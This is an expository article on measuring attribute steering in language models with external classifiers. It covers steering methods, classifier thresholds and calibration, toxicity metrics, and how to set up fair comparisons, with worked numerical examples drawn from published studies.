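# Measuring Attribute Steering in Language Models with External Classifiers

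## What a steering test measures

Steering a language model means making its outputs more likely to have a chosen attribute, a property that a reader can judge present or absent in a text. Examples include positive sentiment, a topic such as sport, and toxicity, which means rude, hateful or threatening language. To test a steering method, researchers usually have the model write hundreds or thousands of texts, run a separate program called a classifier over them, and report the percentage it labels as having the attribute. That percentage depends on the model, but just as much on the classifier and how closely its labels match what people mean by the attribute.

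### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some opening text, called the prompt, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts those numbers into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The text added after the prompt is called the continuation.

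*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. Canberra gets the highest probability, but Melbourne and Sydney also get some, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer even though the model ranks the right one first. Researchers can reduce these errors by lowering the temperature, a setting that shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, or by sampling from only the k most likely tokens at each step.

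Because the model samples its output at random, the same prompt yields different continuations, and only some will have the attribute. A single cheerful continuation is therefore poor evidence that steering worked, since the model might have written it anyway. A test must compare how often the attribute appears over many continuations with steering and many without it. The base rate is the true share of unsteered outputs that have the attribute.

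*ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) steers diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over repeated rounds, working on the whole passage at once rather than from left to right.

*Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) shows how steering changed what GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote after the prompt "The issue focused on". Without steering, GPT-2 wrote about a federal court ruling on restaurant menus, in a passage most readers would call neither positive nor negative. When steered toward positive sentiment, it praised the value of dialogue and used the phrase "Most fantastic of all". When steered toward negative sentiment, it wrote about a "false belief" concerning medical treatment. These samples are flattering because Yu and colleagues used a classifier to select the highest-scoring ones.

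### Ways to steer

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, sort published methods by how they control the output. The simplest is prompting, in which the researcher writes an instruction into the prompt without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on texts that have the attribute, such as a few thousand positive reviews.

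Other methods leave the model as it is and change the next-token probabilities while it writes. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, train one small model on text with a desired attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). At each step they adjust the main model's probability P for every candidate token:

new P ∝ P × (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α

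Suppose the expert gives the token "wonderful" a probability of 4% and the anti-expert gives it 1%. The ratio is 4, so with a steering strength α of 2, the token's weight is multiplied by 4² = 16 before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At α = 0 the model writes as it would without steering, and a negative α steers the other way. GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) also reweights tokens. It uses a small model with two modes, one for each side of the attribute, and applies Bayes' rule to their predictions to calculate the probability that the text will belong to the desired class if it continues with a given token.

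Another family of steering methods changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its next-token probabilities. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) explains the common difference-of-means method, in which the researcher runs the model over texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a positive multiple of the resulting vector to the activations as the model generates text steers the output toward the attribute (elicitation), and adding a negative multiple steers it away (suppression).

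*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes another way to change a model's activations, called PPLM. It attaches a small classifier to the model and, before each new token, shifts the activations in the direction that raises the classifier's score. A classifier used this way during generation is a guiding classifier, while an external classifier is applied only to the finished text.

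Finally, a researcher can generate several candidates from the unsteered model and keep the one that scores best (best-of-n). Dathathri and colleagues tried selection alone, activation changes alone, and both together.

An external classifier is useful here because all of these methods produce text, which it can score without access to the model. The same test can therefore compare a rewritten prompt with a change to the model's internals.

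### What a classifier returns

A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, which researchers often read as the probability that the text has the attribute. To turn scores into labels, researchers set a threshold. Liu and colleagues, for instance, counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, gave it at least 0.5. Under that rule, texts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 count equally as toxic, while a text scoring 0.49 does not count as toxic at all. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

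Any threshold leaves some errors, and a confusion matrix sorts them by kind. Imagine 100 steered outputs, which careful human readers have judged one by one and which a sentiment classifier has then labelled:

| | Classifier: positive | Classifier: not positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: positive | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Readers: not positive | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of actually positive outputs that the classifier labels positive, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of the other outputs that it wrongly labels positive, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Precision is the share of the outputs it labels positive that actually are, here 36 of 48, or 75%.

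The true success rate of steering here is 40%, but the measured rate is 48%. The measured rate is 8 points too high because the 12 false alarms outnumber the 4 misses. Statisticians call reporting the measured rate as the success rate "classify and count."

A classifier's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the example, accuracy is 84%, because 36 positive and 48 negative labels out of 100 are correct. If the classifier instead missed 12 positive outputs and raised 4 false alarms, its accuracy would still be 84%, but the measured rate would fall to 32%, which is 8 points too low. Yu and colleagues report that their sentiment classifier reached 88.5% accuracy on a test set of IMDb film reviews. That figure does not show which way the classifier errs, and its accuracy may differ on text other than film reviews, such as continuations of "The issue focused on".

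### The standard recipe

The sentiment test in Liu and colleagues' paper shows the whole procedure. They collected 100,000 prompts from web text, had unsteered GPT-2 write 25 continuations of each, and labelled the continuations with a public sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. They kept 5,000 "neutral" prompts, those for which the classifier labelled 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations positive. They then steered the model toward positive sentiment, generated 25 new continuations of each prompt, and ran the same classifier on them. It labelled 50.0% of continuations positive without steering and 94.5% with it.

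The difference of about 44 points is the evidence that steering had an effect. Liu and colleagues chose the prompts to produce the 50% starting point, so it doesn't show how positive GPT-2's text is in general. Any success rate depends on the prompts used. The team also assembled 2,500 prompts for which all 25 unsteered continuations were negative. On these, the same steering raised the positive share from 0% to 36.4%, as judged by the same classifier.

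This way of testing developed over about two years. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL from the start on texts preceded by labels such as "Reviews" or "Horror", so that a user could get a style by typing its label. They demonstrated this control with sample outputs and gave no classifier score. Later that year, Dathathri and colleagues measured control using 15 short openings such as "The potato", with an unsteered GPT-2 for comparison. They scored sentiment with a classifier trained on different data from the one that guided the model, and also collected human ratings. Krause and colleagues relied on paid annotators for sentiment and toxicity. For topics, they trained GeDi on half of a set of news articles and an external classifier on the other half. They used the classifier's scores to choose among versions of their method, then had people rate the best one. In 2021, DExperts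 used a classifier to score continuations of thousands of prompts and had human raters judge a small sample.

Steering methods have changed much more since then than the test has. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) study which tokens to steer when adding a vector to the activations. They measure success by how much an external classifier's score changes from that of the unsteered model, excluding the prompt from the scored text. The activation-steering experiments in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also score sentiment with an off-the-shelf classifier, built on the pretrained model RoBERTa and trained on Twitter posts.

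Avrahami and Nachmani apply the same procedure to diffusion language models. They steer by pulling the model's activations toward those of a reference text that has the attribute, and generate 20 continuations for each of 15 prompts. An output is a success if a RoBERTa-based classifier labels it positive or, in a separate experiment, toxic. At the highest steering strength on one such model, LLaDA, the measured success rate was 100.0% for positive sentiment and 71.2% for toxicity. Best-of-n selection on the same model reached only 48.2% and 2.4%, which suggests that rare attributes are harder to elicit.

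### Three things in one percentage

A figure such as 100.0% mixes what the model wrote, what the classifier detects, and what people mean by the attribute. A change in any of them can move it. Dathathri and colleagues had both people and an external classifier judge sentiment, for targets of both kinds, positive and negative, and their results show how far the two can part:

| Method | Target sentiment, according to people | Target sentiment, according to the classifier |
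|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Selection among several samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| Changed activations | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| Changed activations and selection | 73.7% | 78.8% |

The largest gap is in the unsteered row, and much of it comes from how the question was posed. The classifier had learned from film reviews that were either positive or negative, so it had to label every text one or the other, even a text about a court ruling. If it labels 70% of unsteered texts positive, the unsteered model scores 70% when the target is positive and 30% when the target is negative, which averages to 50%. The average would be 50% whatever the model had written. The annotators could answer "neither", so a bland text earned no credit from them.

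The human figures are not a perfect standard either. Annotators saw two texts side by side and chose which one better showed the target sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". A mildly positive text may have lost credit because the text beside it was much more positive. Even so, the result depends heavily on who or what does the judging. Full steering added about 27 points when measured by the classifier and about 54 when judged by people.

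In that comparison, the classifier made steering look less effective than people found it, but it can also make steering look more effective. Dathathri and colleagues included a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positivity, and the classifier labelled 77.8% of its outputs positive. When annotators saw those outputs next to PPLM's, they judged that 13.3% of them had the target sentiment, compared with 84.4% of PPLM's.

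Scoring the same texts with a different classifier can change the percentage. Lorandi and Belz warn that sentiment classifiers can give the same system very different scores, and can even rank systems differently, so they average over three classifiers in their own comparison. Averaging makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one classifier, but it cannot remove an error that all three share.

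People disagree about what counts as toxic. In the training data behind Krause and colleagues' detoxification experiment, profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate all counted. A friendly message full of swear words is toxic by that definition, but not by one that requires hostility toward a person. More troubling, Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies found toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minority identities and in texts by authors from racial minorities. A steering method that only made a model mention such groups more often could therefore raise its measured toxicity without making its writing more hostile. Liu and colleagues' remedy was human judgement, which works only if the judges share a definition, because the true success rate for the same set of texts depends on whether swearing counts as toxic.

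## Defining success and choosing a score

Once researchers have agreed on what counts as positive or toxic, they generate N texts and run the classifier, which gives each text i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1. They then have to combine the N scores into one number, and the obvious ways of doing so can rank steering methods differently.

### Counting labels or averaging scores

The usual number is the share of texts that the classifier labels as the target, which is the measured success rate:

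label share = (number of texts with pᵢ ≥ t) / N

Here t is the threshold, normally 0.5. The main alternative skips the threshold and averages the scores:

mean score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Papers often call this average the mean confidence. Take two imaginary methods that each produce four texts:

| Method | Scores | Label share at 0.5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.10 | 75% | 0.415 |
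| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 50% | 0.50 |

A does better on the count, but B does better on the average. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the share of A's texts that get the label to 0%, even though the texts are the same.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steer diffusion language models toward positive sentiment, sports, and a formal or informal style. They report the mean probability that a classifier gives the target over 200 texts, and argue for this average because it captures the degree of steering. A method that moves confidence from 30% to 85% is stronger, they write, than one that reaches 55%, even though both may exceed a binary threshold.

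A threshold applies to single texts, whereas 55% and 85% are averages over many, and that argument confuses the two. If 55 texts in 100 score near 1 and the rest near 0, the average is about 55%, and so is the share of texts above the threshold. That share then separates the two methods as well as the mean does. Counting labels hides the difference only when many texts score just above the threshold, as A's do. A histogram of the scores would show whether that has happened.

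The word "degree" is a bigger problem, because a classifier's score is supposed to be the probability that a text has the attribute, not how much of it the text has. "I liked it" is mild but unmistakably positive, so a good classifier should score it near 1. According to Perspective's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The score doesn't measure how toxic they would find it.

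Some evidence supports reading scores as degrees. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) prints sample texts whose language grows more negative as the score rises, though only as illustrations. *Steering Without Breaking* reports a larger check, in which an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to rate outputs) decided whether each text had the attribute. The paper compares the share of texts judged to have the attribute with the mean confidence across 4,560 combinations of model, method, target and steering strength, and finds rank correlations of 0.87 for sentiment, 0.92 for topic and 0.83 for style. This is good evidence that mean confidence rises and falls with how often the attribute appears. It is weak evidence about degree, because the judge sorted texts into categories and did not grade them.

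A better argument for the mean rests on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 have the attribute, and likewise for every other score. The sum of calibrated scores is the expected number of texts with the attribute, which is 1.66 of A's four and 2 of B's. On this view, the mean and the label share both estimate the share of texts with the attribute, but the mean would be the better estimate, and A's label share of 75% would be much too high. Statisticians call this use of the mean "probabilistic classify and count", and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it alongside the plain count.

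However, classifiers are often uncalibrated, and one calibrated on one kind of text may not be calibrated on another. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treat Perspective's score as a probability because Perspective's developers calibrated it. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The researchers' own ratings correlated with its scores at 0.83 for 100 web documents and at 0.65 for 100 texts by GPT-2. Correlation does not measure calibration directly, but the lower figure for GPT-2 is a reason not to assume that the scores are calibrated for machine-written text.

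Even a small distortion of the scores can change the results. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) simulates miscalibration by adding a constant b to the log-odds of every score, log(p / (1 − p)), and finds that several methods of estimating a class's share get worse as b grows. Using b = 1 on the eight scores above raises A's mean to 0.62 and B's to 0.55, so A now wins on the mean as well, although the order of the eight texts is unchanged. The label shares also stay the same, but they are no more robust in general. With b = −0.2, A's three narrow successes fall below 0.5 and its label share drops from 75% to 0%.

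A ranking is trustworthy when it holds for both scores and across a range of thresholds. If the table can include only one number, the label share is more practical because people can check each text's label, but not whether a value such as 0.83 is right.

"Confidence" can also mean a judge's certainty in whatever label it chose, even if that label isn't the target. An, Park and colleagues (2026) use the word this way for an LLM judge in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. Their method steers reading level, politeness and toxicity by raising the probability of tokens typical of the target. If a text was meant to be polite and the judge labels it impolite with 95% certainty, its confidence is still 95%. On their reading-level test, plain prompting got relatively high confidence even though only 37% of its texts landed at the intended one of three levels, barely above chance. On politeness,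 their method raised accuracy from 57% to 77% while confidence fell. Either result is compatible with a high or low mean score for the target, which is a different quantity.

### Change from the unsteered model

Any of these scores can also be reported as a change:

change = score with steering − score without steering

Changes in an attribute's frequency are hard to compare when the starting rates differ. A rise from 50% to 58% and a rise from 2% to 10% are both gains of 8 points, but the second is a fivefold increase. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however good the steering method is. Ratios can make small changes look large. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is also fivefold, but 995 of every 1,000 texts still lack the attribute. If a paper reports the rates before and after steering, readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio.

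Elicitation and suppression need separate scores because a combined score can hide failure at one of them. In An and colleagues' toxicity test, some texts were meant to be toxic and others harmless. Prompting achieved an overall accuracy of 50.25%, but the judge found toxicity in only 0.5% of the texts meant to be toxic. Nearly all the accuracy came from the texts meant to be harmless, which a model can produce even if it ignores the instruction. With the researchers' own method, 38.5% of the texts meant to be toxic were judged toxic.

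### When the target is a degree

Sometimes success means reaching a chosen level of an attribute, such as slight formality in an email. Too much of the attribute is then as wrong as too little, but neither the label share nor the mean score will show when an output has too much.

In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) requested text at ten levels, from 0 to 9, of attributes such as anger and formality. Anger has no natural unit, so they had GPT-4 compare sentences in pairs and pick the angrier one. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated sentence should be judged angrier in about 64% of comparisons. On their anger scale, "I respect your opinion" scores about 1,290 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,130.

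For each attribute they choose a lowest and a highest rating, R_min and R_max, and space the n targets evenly between them. If r_c is the average rating of the texts generated at level c, the error is:

target r*_c = R_min + c/(n − 1) × (R_max − R_min)

Mean-MAE = (1/n) × (|r_0 − r*_0| + … + |r_{n−1} − r*_{n−1}|)

With three levels and targets of 900, 1,500 and 2,100, a method whose texts average 1,000, 1,500 and 1,900 has errors of 100, 0 and 200, and a Mean-MAE of 100. (The formula printed in the paper omits the 1/n, although the text describes an average. With ten levels that is a factor of ten, so anyone reusing the metric should say which version they computed.)

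Because r_c is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the texts rate 1,200 and half rate 1,800, their average matches a target of 1,500 exactly, even though no text has that rating. Zhou, Yao and colleagues therefore also report Mean-STD, the standard deviation of the ratings at each level, averaged over the levels.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, apply the same idea to seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. An LLM judge scores each trait from 0 to 100. They measure how each trait's score changes with steering strength on ten questions, use that curve to pick the strength for a requested score, and test it on ten new questions. When they steered Qwen3-8B toward sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, its responses averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

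Across all seven traits, the mean error was 6.1 points for a Llama model, 6.2 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma, but these averages cover different numbers of targets. The researchers set 28 targets for each model and excluded those that the calibration curve could not reach, which left 22 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and only 14 for Gemma. An average error means little without the number of targets, because a method that can produce only easy levels is tested only on those.

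Other researchers plot achieved intensity against requested intensity, fit a line, and report its slope. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) calls this slope "gain". A gain of 1 means that the output moves one-for-one with the request, and 0 means that the request has no effect. A constant error doesn't change the slope, so a method that always overshoots by 20 points can still have a gain of 1. For this reason, the paper also reports the average error at extreme requests. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares its method with numeric instructions in the prompt, using the same 1-to-7 scale for requests and ratings, and reports a steeper slope for its method on 30 of 35 dimensions. A steeper slope is better only up to 1, because above 1 the output changes by more than the request does.

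Steering can also reach the requested level of one property while changing another. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) places each text in a space with one axis per property and splits the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it, which measures side effects. Suppose a user wants formality raised from 0.2 to 0.6 with length held at 0.5, but the output has formality of 0.5 and length of 0.8. The text undershoots by 0.1, a quarter of the requested movement, and has a side effect of 0.3. The total error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, mostly from the unrequested change in length.

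### Several attributes at once

A user who asks for a positive text about sport wants both attributes in the same text. Separate success rates do not reveal how often that happens. If a method succeeds on sentiment 80% of the time and on topic 80% of the time, then out of 100 texts, 20 miss the sentiment and 20 miss the topic. When the same 20 texts miss both, 80 texts succeed fully. When the misses fall on different texts, only 60 do. In general, for success rates a and b:

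max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(a, b)

If success on the two attributes were independent, both would succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of outputs, but there is no particular reason to expect independence. Steering strongly toward one attribute may weaken the other, which would make the two tend to fail on different outputs. With three attributes at 80% each, the possible range for joint success widens to 40% to 80%.

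The direct remedy is to count the texts that pass every classifier:

joint success = (number of texts labelled as the target on every attribute) / N

*Steering Without Breaking* instead averages confidence across the attributes and uses that average to select the steering strength. If half the texts were positive but not about sport, and the other half were about sport but not positive, the average would be around 50% even though joint success would be zero.

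In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) also average over targets. They steer toward up to three conversational tones or debating styles at once and measure the result with a classifier on the model's final-layer activations. The score is the mean probability of the target labels, compared with the unsteered model. Because the classifier ends in a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all the labels add up to one, the mean cannot exceed 50% for two targets or 33% for three. Worse, an output that is entirely one of two requested tones gets the same 50% as an even blend of both.

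To check the classifier, they took the label combinations where its scores for their method and a simpler one differed most, and asked an LLM judge which method's texts better matched the target labels. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, which is low because these should have been the easiest cases to agree on.

### Three scores for toxicity

Toxicity research has its own scores, because it usually starts from the worry that a model will occasionally produce something awful. Gehman and colleagues introduced two, computed from k = 25 continuations of each prompt, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, uses a third as its main toxicity score:

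- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's k continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or more.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that the classifier labels toxic.

Toxic fraction is simply the label share again. The name "toxicity probability" is the one that misleads. For ordinary GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 48%, which sounds as if half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If each continuation independently has a chance q of being toxic, then:

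chance of at least one in k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 2% and k = 25, the chance that at least one continuation exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A 48% chance requires a rate of only 2.6% per continuation if all prompts are equally risky, and a somewhat higher average rate if some are riskier than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of unsteered GPT-2 continuations exceeded the 0.5 threshold.

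The same average rate can give different toxicity probabilities, depending on how the risk is spread over prompts. With an average rate of 2%, the toxicity probability is the 40% above if every prompt carries a 2% risk, but only 2% if 2% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do. Reporting both scores therefore gives more information than reporting either alone.

Both of Gehman and colleagues' scores also rise with k, the number of continuations per prompt, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) generates 20 continuations per prompt, while HELM generates five, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of being toxic, the same model's toxicity probability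 would be 33% with 20 continuations and 10% with five.

This may have affected a ranking in the original paper. Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts of 17% for PPLM, which shifts activations using a guiding classifier, and 23% for GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text. But they sampled only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. If draws are independent, 17% in ten draws could be as much as 37% in 25. PPLM may still be the safer of the two, but these figures are not enough to show that.

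Even the definition of toxicity probability has changed over time. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average toxicity score across outputs. The paper reports a toxicity probability of 99.5% for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86. An average score cannot be higher than the expected maximum, so the 99.5% must be some kind of count.

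Which score to use depends on the purpose and on the direction of steering:

| Score | In suppression | In elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic fraction | How often a single output is still toxic | How often a single attempt succeeds |
| Toxicity probability | How often someone who draws k outputs meets at least one toxic one | For how many prompts k attempts yield at least one success |
| Expected maximum toxicity | How high the worst of k outputs scores | How high the best of k attempts scores |

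For suppression, scores computed over many draws are useful because one bad output can cause harm. Gehman and colleagues interpret the expected maximum as how toxic the worst output is, but Perspective's score is the likelihood that a reader would call a text toxic. A maximum of 0.95 means that almost any reader would call that output toxic, but it may still be an ordinary insult.

Toxic fraction is normally the right score for elicitation, because toxicity probability gets close to 100% too early. Over 25 independent draws, a method that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a toxicity probability of 99.6%, almost the same as a method that succeeds on 90%. Toxicity probability suits narrower purposes where failed attempts matter little, such as collecting one toxic example per prompt to test a filter.

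## Setting up a fair comparison of steering methods

Success rates are a fair way to rank two steering methods only if both were tested in the same way. Papers often differ in their prompts, base models, text lengths and tuning, and any of these differences can change the success rate even when the methods steer equally well.

### Neutral prompts and an unsteered baseline

A fair test needs prompts that leave room for steering to have a visible effect. If a model already continues a prompt positively 95% of the time, a method that does nothing will seem to succeed. For sentiment, the standard choice is the 5,000 neutral prompts from Liu and colleagues, for which a classifier labelled about half of GPT-2's continuations positive. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) and *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) both reuse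 them. The other common choice is the short openings from the PPLM experiments, such as "The potato".

Prompts that look neutral can still lead a model towards positive or negative text. Tallini and colleagues made prompts from the first eight tokens of film reviews and dropped any that contained a word from a sentiment word list. Their classifier still labelled 63% to 68% of the unsteered continuations positive, depending on the model. The 5,000 standard prompts may be similarly skewed for models other than GPT-2. The second step is therefore to run the unsteered model on the same prompts with the same settings. Without that baseline, a positive rate of 65% could mean that the steering worked or that the model writes mostly positive text by default.

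The baseline also needs new continuations, not the ones used to select the prompts. Liu and colleagues report a baseline of exactly 0.00% positive for their 2,500 "negative" prompts, apparently because they reused the continuations from selection. A prompt that leads to positive text 5% of the time still has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of producing the 25 negatives in a row required for selection, so new continuations would probably include some positives. This hardly matters for their full method, which reached 36.4% positive, but it matters more for the version with only an anti-expert, since some of its 4.4% might have appeared without steering.

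A plain instruction in the prompt is a useful second baseline because most users would try it first. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested 23 methods on matched models and tasks and found that no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Readers can miss this when a paper compares its method only with the unsteered model.

### Equal budgets

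Steering methods differ greatly in speed. Lorandi and Belz timed several of them on sentiment. PPLM took about 37 seconds per text, GeDi 2.8 seconds, and Prior CTG, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, 0.35 seconds. In the time PPLM takes to generate one text, Prior CTG could generate about 100, and a classifier could pick the best. A comparison that allows each method one text therefore gives PPLM about 100 times as much computing time as Prior CTG. Researchers can give every method the same time per prompt, or at least report the time per text alongside the success rate.

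Methods that need a lot of compute may also be tested on fewer prompts. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only a tenth of their prompts, which makes its score less precise than the others.

The methods should also be compared on the same base model and with texts of the same length. If one method steers a larger model than another, the result mixes the effects of steering and model size. Text length changes how much evidence the classifier has to work with, and a longer text also has more opportunity to drift from the target.

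Comparisons of methods that add vectors to a model's activations should also account for the size of those vectors. Tallini and colleagues rescaled each variant of their method so that the total size of its added vectors roughly matched that of the ordinary difference-of-means method. Otherwise, a variant could score better just because its vectors were larger. The match is only approximate, because a vector of a given size can have more effect in one part of a model than in another.

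### Tuning steering strength on separate prompts

Most methods have an adjustable steering strength, and researchers have to try several values. Choosing the best value on the test prompts inflates the reported success rate. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 70%, and each measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 73% on average. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the success rate on another avoids this inflation.

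Liu and colleagues picked a strength of 3.2 from a curve computed on 1,000 of their neutral prompts, which seem to be part of the test set. This probably inflated their results only slightly, since they adjusted a single number and the curve was smooth. The inflation can be larger when researchers search over several settings at once. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares ways of collecting the activations for a steering vector, guards against this by selecting two layers and a strength on validation questions and measuring success on different questions. It repeats the procedure over five random splits. The better collection method still beat the weaker one by 20 to 41 percentage points.

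Tuning also needs a limit on damage to the text, or it will tend to select strengths that ruin it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example by ignoring the prompt, and then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality within a set limit. Tallini and colleagues similarly reject any strength that more than doubles the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia articles, or that lowers its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 1%. They then choose the most effective remaining strength.

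Even when methods share a perplexity limit, a comparison can be unfair if one method is tuned over too narrow a range of strengths. Tallini and colleagues tuned a competing method, SMH, only within the range its developers had published. On film-review openings, where the goal was to make the text less positive, SMH left 55% of Mistral-7B's outputs positive, compared with 0.9% for their own method, LocUS. But SMH did not raise perplexity at all, while LocUS raised it from 6.8 to 11.6. SMH was well below the perplexity limit, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

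Using a method's published default settings instead of tuning it is risky. When Krause and colleagues moved PPLM from a medium-sized GPT-2 to the largest one, they tried five step sizes to find a good balance between sentiment and text quality. If a researcher carefully tunes a new method but runs the old ones on defaults, the results will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

### Clean text, repeated runs and saved outputs

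Before scoring, the researcher has to remove any text that reveals the target attribute. CTRL, for example, starts from a label such as "Reviews Rating: 5.0" when the user wants positive text. If that label stays in, the classifier may respond to it instead of what the model wrote, which would inflate the score.

Including the prompt in the scored text usually makes steering look less effective than it is. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* scored the prompt and continuation together. When the prompt is negative, a short positive continuation may not change the label. On neutral prompts, the shared text makes all methods look more alike. Keeping the prompt can still be reasonable, since a continuation such as "was not one of them" means little alone. Researchers can score the texts both with and without the prompt, as long as they treat every method the same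 way.

The next step is to repeat the run with several seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws, because a single seed may happen to favour one method. Comparing results across seeds shows how much of a difference between methods comes from sampling, but not whether the difference would hold on other prompts.

Avrahami and Nachmani's sentiment test has this second problem, with 20 continuations for each of 15 prompts. That makes 300 outputs but not 300 independent observations, because continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two continuations of one prompt, and there are m continuations per prompt, then:

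effective sample size = number of outputs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the 300 outputs carry as much information as about 62 independent ones. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is then about 12 points, compared with 6 if the outputs are treated as independent. Running three seeds on the same 15 prompts would triple the outputs to 900 but raise the effective sample only to about 70. Generating one continuation for each of 300 different prompts would give a much larger effective sample with the same compute as the original 300 outputs. If the prompts are fixed, a researcher can still get valid margins of error by resampling whole prompts, with all their continuations, instead of single outputs.

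Finally, it helps to save every output with its prompt, target, seed and settings, so that other researchers can score the same texts with a new classifier or look for mistakes. If only the percentages are saved, examining a strange result requires rerunning the whole experiment, which may introduce new errors.

### Twelve systems on one test

Lorandi and Belz made the broadest attempt to compare older steering systems on the same test. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and found 44 that controlled sentiment, topic or the inclusion of chosen keywords. Only ten of these had both public code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics did not match the others and added two widely used systems from outside the archive. They also added two general chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, which they steered by prompting, bringing the total to 12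 systems.

Each system generated texts from four prompt sets: 35 PPLM openings, the 5,000 neutral prompts, 1,571 story openings, and 625 image captions and similar sentences. Lorandi and Belz ran nearly all combinations with three seeds. For sentiment and topic, they scored every text with three classifiers and averaged the results. The overall scores weight each prompt set by its size, so the 5,000 neutral prompts account for 69% of the total and the PPLM openings for less than 1%.

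Nine of the systems could control sentiment. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier labelled with the target sentiment, combining positive and negative targets. For the two chat models, it gives results for the version with an instruction but no examples.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
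| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

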